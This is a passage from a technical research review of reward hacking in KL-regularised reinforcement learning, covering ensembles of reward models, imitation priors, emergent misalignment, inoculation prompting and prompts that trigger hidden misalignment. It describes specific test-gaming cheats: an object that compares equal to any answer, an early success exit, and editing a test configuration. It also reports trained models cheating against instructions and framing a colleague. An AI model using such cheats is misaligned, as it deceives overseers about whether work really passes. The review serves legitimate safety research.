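Conditioning on success shifts belief towards the reward functions that score the base model's outputs highly, because Z_k is larger for those functions. In the example above, this raises the expected reward of the uncertain answer from 2 to about 3.5, although nobody has collected new ratings.

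One repair is to keep the original beliefs. We work out the posterior q_k that each reward function would produce if it were right, and then average these posteriors:

optimistic rule: q(x) ∝ Σ p(k) Z_k q_k(x)

averaged posteriors: q(x) = Σ p(k) q_k(x).

The two formulas differ only in the factor Z_k, which is the wishful part of the update. Without it, the probability of the answer with the uncertain reward falls from 73% to 35%, and the answer with a certain reward of 2.5 is again more likely.

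The three-answer example shows how much this affects hacking. Suppose the designers are sure about the good and mediocre answers but think the hack is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. The table gives the results at β = 0.5.

| Rule | Probability of the hack | True value if the hack is worth −1 | True value if it is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33% | 0.27 | 1.57 |
| Averaged posteriors | 25% | 0.42 | 1.40 |
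| Expected reward | 1.7% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Pessimistic | 0.1% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Averaged over the two possibilities, all four rules have an expected true value between 0.88 and 0.92. The optimistic rule carries a large risk for almost no gain on average.

The optimistic rule is also sensitive to a constant added to every score of one reward function. Such a constant should change nothing, but it changes Z_k. If we add 1 to all three scores of the function that rates the hack at −1, its credibility relative to the other function rises by a factor of 7.4, and the hack's probability drops from 33% to 10%. Averaging the posteriors avoids this problem because each q_k is normalised separately. Using the expected reward also avoids it because the constant shifts every answer's mean equally.

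### Assuming good luck

The same fault appears in control as inference when the environment behaves randomly. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or bet on a fair coin that pays 2 for heads and −2 for tails. The bet is worth 0 on average. At β = 0.5, its effective reward under the optimistic rule is

0.5 × log((exp(4) + exp(−4))/2) = 1.65.

If the agent had no initial preference, it now bets 79% of the time. Conditioning on success also changes the probability of heads, to 99.97% in the posterior.

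Levine explains this as an agent that can change the odds in its surroundings but incurs a penalty for departing from the true ones. Here the penalty for near-certain heads is only 0.35, which leaves 1.65 of the 2 the agent expects to win. Over many steps, the effect appears because the agent values its next state by the logarithm of the average exponentiated value, so one excellent outcome can outweigh several likely and terrible ones.

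Levine's remedy is to approximate this posterior as closely as possible with a distribution that leaves the environment unchanged. The agent's choice of actions may change, but the coin has to stay fair. The bet's value is then an ordinary average instead of the logarithm of an average exponential. This makes the bet worth 0, and the agent takes it only 12% of the time.

The same remedy works for an uncertain reward function. We can look for the distribution closest to the wishful posterior while requiring that beliefs about the reward stay at p(k). Up to a constant, the KL divergence to minimise is

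KL(π, π0) − (1/β) × (expected reward under π and p),

and the minimum is at π0(x) exp(E[r(x)]/β), rescaled. This is the expected-reward rule.

There are two ways to hold the beliefs fixed. Averaging the posteriors gives the hack a probability of 25%, and the expected-reward rule gives it 1.7%. Averaging the posteriors is equivalent to picking one reward function at random and trusting it completely, and half the time that function scores the hack highly. The expected-reward rule averages the scores before the exponential magnifies them, so the hack gets a score of 1, the same as the good answer.

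If the designers' beliefs are right and they want the highest expected reward after the KL penalty, they should use the expected reward. The objective is linear in the reward, so its average over the possible reward functions depends only on each answer's mean score. Hahami and colleagues describe the optimistic rule as the Bayes-optimal use of an uncertain reward under the exponential likelihood. That rule gives the correct posterior for the invented event, but it does not maximise this objective. The case for pessimism is that the designers' beliefs may be wrong. Training favours answers with high scores, so it will tend to find answers whose mean scores are too high.

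### When optimism pays

In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) make what looks like the opposite complaint, that control as inference ignores uncertainty an agent could resolve by trying things out.

Their example is close to the bet above, except that someone tossed the coin once, before the agent arrived. One action always gives a reward of 2 or always gives −2, and the agent doesn't know which. Another gives 1, and the rest give just under 1. If 2 and −2 are equally likely and there are more than six rounds to play, the agent should try the unknown action immediately. Compared with taking the known reward of 1, it loses 3 once if the unknown action gives −2, and gains 1 in every round if it gives 2.

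The usual algorithms put the expected reward into the exponential, so the unknown action scores 0. With 100 actions and β = 0.5, an agent would choose it about once in 730 rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the answer from the start. The best possible strategy has an average regret of 1.5. With the usual algorithms, regret grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

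K-learning addresses this by averaging the exponential over the agent's beliefs, as the optimistic rule does. The unknown action then scores 1.65, and the agent above would try it about once in 28 rounds. With a suitable β, K-learning's regret is at most 2.2, however many actions there are.

Optimism works here because the agent finds out the truth by acting and can use it afterwards. When training against a fixed reward model, however, the model being trained can write the hack a million times and score 3 each time without anyone learning that it is worth −1. Optimism could still help developers choose which answers to send to human raters, although Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by the disagreement between reward models worked no better than choosing them at random.

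*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) takes the criticism further, arguing that the exponentiated reward is an arbitrary stand-in for the probability that an action is optimal, and that the resulting posteriors need not resemble an agent's real beliefs. In the three-answer example, the designers think there is a 50% chance that the hack is the best answer. The optimistic posterior gives it 33%, and the expected-reward posterior 1.7%. Neither figure is meant to be the probability that the hack is best, although the name "optimality event" suggests otherwise.

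Tarbouriech and colleagues also show that it matters when an agent commits to a belief. Their agent walks along a chain of states towards a final reward that is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Each step carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can leave at any point. If it decides afresh at each state, continuing with the probability that continuing is best, it leaves half the time at every step. With 20 states, it needs about 524,000 attempts on average to reach the end, even though leaving partway is not the best plan for either reward. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one possibility from the agent's beliefs and follows the best plan for it throughout, so it reaches the end in two attempts on average. Averaging the posteriors is a softened form of Thompson sampling, since it picks one reward function for the whole answer. It is therefore well justified for exploration,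 but with a fixed reward model it only makes some answers follow the wrong function.

A later proposal, *EUBRL* (2025), splits the optimality event into two parts, one that rewards exploration when the agent is uncertain and one that depends on the estimated reward when it is confident.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers need a distribution over rewards to use any of these rules, but an ordinary reward model gives only one number. The usual solution is to train several reward models separately, as an ensemble, and use the spread of their scores on an answer as the uncertainty.

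Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplying the true scores. They trained ensembles of five small reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, and combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

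With best-of-n and clean labels, all three methods raised the final true score by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, the gain reached about 75%. The mean still led to overoptimisation with the noisy labels, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

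Hahami and colleagues show that all three methods are versions of the pessimistic rule, which approaches the mean as the adversary's β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. The variance penalty is the bell-curve formula, with a weight of 1/(2β) on the variance. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests, the best weight was 0.5, or β = 1. With β set to 0.01, the KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs, the formula would give a weight of 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen weight may make up for poorly calibrated uncertainty.

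The bell curve can also be a bad approximation. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 3 and the other two give it −1. At β = 0.2, the exact pessimistic score is −0.68, but the score with the variance penalty is −4.2, far below any of the ten models' scores. Small ensembles also give unreliable variance estimates, and an estimate from five scores is typically off by about 70%.

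Caution can also increase reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies models trained first on a fixed dataset and then on fresh answers scored by an ensemble of three reward models. Constraining models more tightly to the reference model in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second, through answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. Staying close to a reference model is different from marking down uncertain scores, but developers often use both for the same purpose.

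### Errors that every member shares

In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the labels came from the same reward model that defined the true value. Some labels were wrong, but the errors were random, so the ensemble had no consistent bias to learn. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences and had more mixed results.

In one study, researchers pretrained five language models of each size with different random seeds. For each task, they trained five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per task and size. These 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. The comparisons had left the reward models' behaviour on high-scoring answers largely undetermined.

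Reward model ensembles made more varied errors when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. In a summarising task, the summaries chosen by best-of-n beat the original model's 90% of the time with separate pretraining runs, 87.3% with a shared run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some errors with the reward models being tested. A separate language model also favoured the ensembles when used as the judge, but it detected more hacking after reinforcement learning.

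Some hacks survived in every ensemble. After training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the helpfulness data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since making fewer claims leaves less room for error. The ensemble members all gave these answers high scores, so penalizing disagreement could not help. Eisenstein and colleagues think that reward models extrapolate in the same way far from their training data, so their scores agree most where they have the least data to support them.

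Comparing scores across an ensemble also requires a common zero, because each member's scores for a prompt may all be shifted by a different constant. The minimum of five scores means little if one member's scores are consistently lower than the rest. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty during training that pulled the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

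Suppose the members of an ensemble are independent draws from some training process, and r̄ is the average reward function that the process produces. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that the expected true value of a language model trained on the mean of n members approaches that of a model trained on r̄, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true value, a large enough ensemble eliminates the hacking. But if all members share a bias, r̄ contains it too, and a larger ensemble only reproduces the biased result more reliably.

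The proof bounds the difference in expected true value between two trained models by a constant times the typical difference between their rewards on the base model's answers. Averaging n independent draws shrinks the difference in rewards, but the constant can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest reward in absolute value. With rewards of up to 3 and β = 0.5, that is about 325,000. The theorem is useful for understanding what an ensemble converges to, but it gives no useful guarantee for an ensemble of five.

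In the three-answer example, every reward model that fits the raters' choices well scores the hack 2 points higher than the good answer. The mean of these models is the original reward and their variance is zero, so the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all give the hack a probability of 49% at β = 0.5.

Most ensembles fall somewhere between independent errors and identical ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all J members share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent, then

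variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement between ensemble members measures only their individual errors, which averaging already reduces, and not the error they share, which averaging leaves intact. An ensemble of J members whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. Afrin and Shihab measured about 1.5 for an ensemble of four. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

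In another experiment, a small language model wrote 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored the attempts so that one could be chosen per problem. Averaging the judges' scores led to a correct choice 10.0% of the time. Using the minimum score or a variance penalty each gave 10.8%, and the best single judge gave 7.5%, but none of these differed reliably from the average. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. The language model solved only 3% of problems in a single attempt, so stronger models might give different results. Still, reducing the errors these judges shared could have helped much more than finding a better formula for combining their scores.

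Methods that lower the reward where a system is uncertain depend on the system being more uncertain where the reward is wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) explicitly assumes that the expected error is bounded by a function that rises with measured uncertainty. The method discounts rewards when value estimates in an ensemble disagree or when annotators disagree. It reduced hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated environments with simulated annotators. A falsehood that fools every annotator would produce no disagreement and so receive no discount.

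Afrin and Shihab prove that we can't tell from an ensemble's scores alone whether its members share an error. If we add any amount to an answer's true value and subtract the same amount from every member's error, the scores stay the same. Five scores of 3 for the hack are equally consistent with a true value of 3 and no error, or a true value of −1 and a shared error of 4.

Distinguishing these cases requires an outside measure of quality, which has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab used another learned judge as the standard and obtained a figure of 1.5 independent members. That figure may be too low, because random noise in the standard looks like an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab also compared two such standards from different model families, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

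## A base model that makes hacks likely

The posterior depends on the base model as well as the reward, so a model will hack more after training if its base model already hacked often. Suppose developers keep the faulty reward in the three-answer example but cut the base model's probability of writing the hack from 1% to 0.01%, giving the difference to the mediocre answer. After training at β = 0.5, the model writes the hack 1% of the time instead of 49%, and the expected true value is 0.86 instead of −0.04.

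This protection weakens as β falls, and at β = 0.25 the hack's probability is back up to 37%. Cutting the prior a hundredfold lowers the hack's log-odds by a fixed 4.6 (log 100), while the reward's contribution of 2/β grows as β falls. The hack becomes more likely than the good answer below β = 0.51 with the original prior, below 0.23 after one hundredfold cut and below 0.15 after a second. Each cut has the same effect as lowering the hack's score by 4.6β, which is 2.3 points at β = 0.5 but only 1.15 at β = 0.25. A cleaner prior still helps, since the first cut raises the best true value that any β can reach from 0.59 to 0.88. Only a prior probability of exactly zero would protect at every β, and language models give every token some probability.

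### What an imitator cannot rule out

A base model may give hacks some probability because people wrote hacks in its training data, or because the data don't rule them out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study the second case in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. They imagine a trusted demonstrator who never does a certain bad thing, an imitator that learns to predict the demonstrator, and an agent that maximises an imperfect reward while staying within a KL budget of the imitator. The budget is meant to keep the agent close to the demonstrator too.

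KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances guarantees that two points near a third are also near each other. Write τ for the demonstrator, π0 for the imitator and π for the agent. Cohen and colleagues show that KL(τ, π0) and KL(π, π0) can both be as small as we like while KL(π, τ) is infinite. Suppose the demonstrator never deletes a failing test and the imitator does so 1% of the time. Then KL(τ, π0) is 0.01. An agent that also deletes tests 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator. Imitation training makes KL(τ, π0) small, which mainly ensures that the imitator can do whatever the demonstrator does. It is much less effective at removing things the demonstrator would never do.

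The paper's main theorem shows how cheaply an agent can exploit this in a new situation. The imitator is an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every computer program that might be producing the demonstrator's actions. A program's prior weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so short programs start out more credible. The imitator predicts with the posterior mixture of all these programs, written ξ. Let K(·) be the length of the shortest program that computes something, U the reward to be maximised, and E an event that has never happened before. When E happens, then for any value v below the highest attainable expected reward, there is a way of acting π that earns more than v and satisfies

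KL(π, ξ) < (d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)) / log 2.

Here d is a small constant, and vξ is v multiplied by the probability the imitator gave the history so far. So if the new event and the reward are both simple to describe, a policy can get near-maximal reward with only a small KL divergence, however well the demonstrator behaved.

The proof starts with any program that predicts the demonstrator. A modified version behaves identically until E happens and pursues U from then on. The modification takes Δ extra bits, so the new program's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, and the data cannot have changed their relative weights. The imitator therefore still gives a share of at least 2^−Δ to the hypothesis that the demonstrator will start maximising U. Adopting that behaviour adds at most Δ × log 2 nats to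 the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, about half the theorem's bound of Δ / log 2. With 20 extra bits, the increase is at most 13.9 nats.

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they appear in it, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

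The imitator has never seen the demonstrator in the new situation, so it is right to be somewhat uncertain, and this does little harm to its predictions. That uncertainty becomes dangerous when an optimiser searches the behaviours the imitator considers possible for ones that earn reward. The theorem shows only that such behaviour exists within the budget, and no real system can run this ideal predictor. Whether real networks favour short programs in a similar way is an open question, which Cohen and colleagues approached with an experiment.

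### The silent teacher

In the experiment, an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation with a student, and Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Mixtral was also the reference model for the KL divergence, which was limited to a total of 10 or 20 nats over the whole 256-token transcript.

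With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so more of them fit into a transcript, and the agent dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more. It used most of its budget on the first few silent turns. Mixtral would probably have continued the pattern after that anyway, so staying silent used very little more. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred untrained Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

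With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from Mixtral's model of them. Nobody counted such conversations, but the guess is reasonable. Lengthening the conversation without raising the total budget left silence just as common at 10 nats and made it more common at 20. A small KL divergence per token is therefore not reassuring, since a long text can include one switch that adds a lot of divergence and then many tokens that add little.

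The reward was also flawed, since it gave half marks for silence. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's premise that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general. But it does show that a simple and very unusual pattern of behaviour can fit within a KL budget that looks strict.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. The imitator keeps the reasonably credible hypotheses about the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

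In the three-answer example, suppose the base model assigns 90% probability to a demonstrator who never writes the hack and 10% to one who writes it one time in ten. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the two and writes the hack 1% of the time, as the base model does. The cautious imitator gives the hack zero probability, the good answer 45.5% and the mediocre one 44.5%, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. No reward can then raise the hack's probability above zero, however small β is.

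As long as the true demonstrator is among the credible hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. A low enough threshold for credibility keeps the true demonstrator in the set with high probability. But it also keeps more hypotheses whose predictions can differ, so the imitator asks for help more often, although these requests become rare over time.

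No one knows how to compute this imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the important hypotheses. The method also assumes that the demonstrator is trustworthy. If the people who wrote the training data hack 1% of the time, every credible hypothesis will assign hacking a probability near 1%, and so will the cautious imitator.

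### A prior that is too sure of itself

The opposite error also occurs. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots that learn from a few expert demonstrations and then improve by reinforcement learning. The prior is a neural network that predicts a bell curve over actions in each situation, with mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0. The spread should be large in situations the expert never visited, but with standard training it fell almost to zero there.

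The KL penalty then becomes enormous. If the robot's average action is μ, the penalty includes the term (μ − μ0)²/(2σ0²). When μ and μ0 differ by 1, this term is 0.5 for σ0 = 1, 50 for σ0 = 0.1, and 5,000 for σ0 = 0.01. The gradients also become very large, and training drags the robot towards a guess with no evidence behind it. Imposing a minimum spread limits the penalty and gradients, but training still pulls the robot towards the bad guess. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. Their method clearly outperformed earlier ones on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

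This remedy conflicts with Cohen and colleagues'. Rudner and colleagues want a wide prior in unfamiliar situations so that the reward determines what the model does, because they trust the reward. If the reward is unreliable in those situations, a wide prior allows hacks, and asking for help is safer. How uncertain the prior should be far from the data therefore depends on how reliable the reward is there.

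### A hack as evidence about its author

So far we have treated the prior as a separate probability for each answer. But a language model also learns which kinds of text go together. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest thinking of such a model as a predictor of the world that produced its training data. Given some text, the predictor infers the circumstances that probably led to it, then uses them to predict what would come next. They compare this to learning that someone will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, which strongly implies that the treasure was already there yesterday.

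Fine-tuning might work similarly. Under what Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, a model trained on a reward is still a predictor, but it now predicts text that satisfies some condition. They consider this plausible but uncertain, because training might instead turn the model's machinery for predicting goal-directed people into an agent with its own goals. Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward doesn't determine the condition. A reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. A reward for passing tests fits both a skilled programmer and a cheat, or only a cheat if the model can't pass them honestly.

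An example with invented numbers shows how much one hack could reveal about an author's honesty. Suppose the base model attributes 99% of assistant text to careful authors, who cheat on tests once in a thousand tries, and 1% to dishonest authors, who cheat half the time. After a single hack, the probability that the author is dishonest rises from 1% to 83%. If dishonest authors also lie about their work 40% of the time and careful ones never do, the expected rate of lying rises from 0.4% to 33%, even though no one has rewarded a lie.

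This is Bayesian reasoning, but it doesn't follow from the formula for the posterior, which applies to one prompt at a time. The formula determines the best distribution over answers to a coding prompt but doesn't constrain how the model answers a question about its loyalties. The update can spread to other prompts only if the network represents something like an author that affects its answers to many prompts, and training changes that representation. Only experiments can show whether this happens.

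### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the models also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. They called this emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts said the insecure code was for a security course, which suggests that it depended more on the apparent intent behind the code than on the code itself.

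Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025), found a similar effect from ordinary reward hacking. The researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that standard alignment training afterwards made the model safe in chat-like conversations, but that misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent.

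The same study has the best evidence that associations in the prior matter. When the researchers trained the model on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad character, the wider misalignment disappeared. The conditioning account predicts this result, but accumulated side effects of learning to cheat can't easily explain it.

The UK AI Security Institute then tried to reproduce the study with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models could cheat in three ways: returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, ending the program with a success code before the tests finish, or editing a configuration file so that every test passes. When the prompt described these cheats and asked the models not to use them,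 all four still learned to cheat under most settings.

Wider misalignment was much less consistent. In the runs that learned about cheating only from documents, two models learned to cheat, and their average misalignment score across the evaluations was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of that came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one run did 65% of the time. The smaller model's increase was hard to distinguish from that of a control model, which had the same training with the cheats disabled and also became slightly more misaligned. Two of the four models became more misaligned from the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found.

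Reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour but doesn't always, and no one can yet reliably predict which models will be affected.

### Permitting the hack

If a hack does harm because it is evidence of a dishonest author, developers can prevent this by asking for the hack. Suppose the prompt in the calculation above requests a program that merely passes the tests, and careful and dishonest authors both comply half the time. A hack is then no evidence of dishonesty, and the probability that the author is dishonest stays at 1%. Two groups published this idea in October 2025 as inoculation prompting. Developers include the request during training and leave it out afterwards.

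In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming answers that all hard-coded the result of the visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later hacked less and solved more problems correctly than one trained with ordinary prompts. With two of the four wordings, the model did better than before training. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But it could be brittle. In the sycophancy test, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction greatly weakened it.

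Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea on emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on reward hacks and on odd tastes in art and music, each of which made it more broadly misaligned. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour. A similarly worded neutral prompt about writing code did not help. In another test, they first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against learning to speak Spanish, because it already associated Bob with Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

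Both groups used supervised training on fixed examples. Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, and it has used the method to train its production models. Golechha and colleagues could not clearly reproduce this result. They tried six prompts on one 7-billion-parameter model, and on two of the tests misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts. The model learned to cheat with all six prompts, and it learned fastest when the prompt asked it to cheat. In reinforcement learning, permission to cheat may therefore limit what a model learns from cheating without stopping the cheating.

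### Misalignment behind a trigger

Inoculation can also leave the bad behaviour in place under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that an inoculation prompt became a trigger for misalignment, as did harmless prompts of similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or including its reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

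Diluting bad data had a similar result. Models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations looked almost perfectly aligned on standard questions, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, with only 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 31%. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

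A Bayesian reader could reach the same conclusion from such data. If every fish recipe is poisonous and every other recipe is fine, the best hypothesis is that the author is dangerous around fish, and adding more safe recipes only makes that hypothesis more precise. The triggers with opposite meanings are harder to explain, because a careful reader would distinguish a prompt that forbids a behaviour from one that requests it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark bad training data and found the same weakness. Misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the word "quarantine" appeared in the prompt, and negating the marked prompt often still produced bad behaviour. These models seem to have learned a link to the words as much as an inference about the situation.

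*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the triggers. It keeps the inoculation prompt on the examples that show the unwanted trait and gives the clean examples various other prompts, including negations of the inoculation prompt. The model therefore also trains on examples that pair similar wording with good behaviour.

### Rival explanations

Inoculation may have a simpler explanation than inference about authors. In supervised training, the push on the model's raw score for an answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. If a prompt raises the probability of a hack from 1% to 50%, this push roughly halves, and it should affect the model's other behaviour less. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that inoculated data are less surprising to the model and so put less pressure on it to change everywhere. This fits Wichers and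 colleagues' finding that prompts which elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the prompts made the untrained model hack, yet some still worked, which neither explanation easily accounts for. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often fail to elicit harmful behaviour, possibly because the model refuses, so developers may not be able to find a prompt that inoculates well.

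In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried to distinguish two explanations of misalignment. One is that the model infers what kind of author it should write as, and the other is accumulation, in which misalignment is a side effect of changing weights that many behaviours share. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions during later training on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, whereas blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any training, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

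A representation of the speaker therefore existed before the bad training, and the misalignment depended on it. Nadaf also found that inoculation made the first training step smaller and also changed its direction. Other results fit the inference account less well. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the intervention may simply have prevented it from playing any bad character. A first training step on ordinary chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did. In the finished models, code written for educational purposes led to at least as much misalignment as insecure code, the reverse of Betley and colleagues' result.

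*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. Models trained on harmful data gave more extreme answers when playing a role, and less consistent ones when asked the same question again. This damage could occur alongside a shift towards a bad character. As *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out, the persona account doesn't specify how coherent the new character should be, so incoherent answers don't refute it.

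None of these experiments depends on the exact match between reward training and Bayes' rule. Emergent misalignment also occurs in supervised training, and it occurred in Golechha and colleagues' document runs, which had no KL penalty and therefore no target posterior. The results support the looser claim that a model's existing associations shape what it learns from a hack. Anthropic's documents are good evidence for this, though there is also good evidence, from the triggers with opposite meanings, that the process is cruder than proper Bayesian inference. It is a separate question whether some models learn to seek reward itself rather than to imitate a dishonest author.

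### Choosing a remedy

Removing hacks from the pretraining data lowers their prior probability, but it can't be expected to bring that probability close to zero, because Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitator gives weight to simple behaviours it has never seen. Filtering out text about villains to improve the model's idea of its own character may also achieve less than hoped. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on human-written documents linked to misaligned personas did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content turned into instructions and responses did. Unlike a response, a document about a villain is evidence that villains exist rather than evidence about the assistant. Anthropic's result suggests that adding documents that change the meaning of a hack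 may work better than removing documents about bad people.

Developers can also change the reference model, since the KL penalty doesn't have to use the model that training starts from. The exact optimum depends on the reference rather than the starting model, so a reference trained on honest solutions would lower the hack's intercept. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations still showed misalignment when a prompt resembled the code. A reference that behaves well in conversation may therefore be a poor one for programming, so developers should train and test it on the tasks they will use for reinforcement learning.

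The cautious imitator would offer the strongest protection if someone could build it and the demonstrators never hack. Inoculation is far easier because it takes only one added instruction, but it works against the other remedies by making hacks more likely during training. In the three-answer example, if permission raises the hack's base probability from 1% to 10%, its probability after training at β = 1 rises from 10% to 53%. The developer accepts this in the hope that the finished model will hack only when given the training prompt, and should therefore test it with prompts similar to that one, including some that forbid the hack.

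## The gap between the Bayesian answer and the trained model

Real training falls short of the posterior q, and the trained model π gets β KL(π, q) less penalised reward than q does. If π and q are equally far from the base model, their penalties cancel, and β KL(π, q) is how much less reward π gets than q.

### How close training comes

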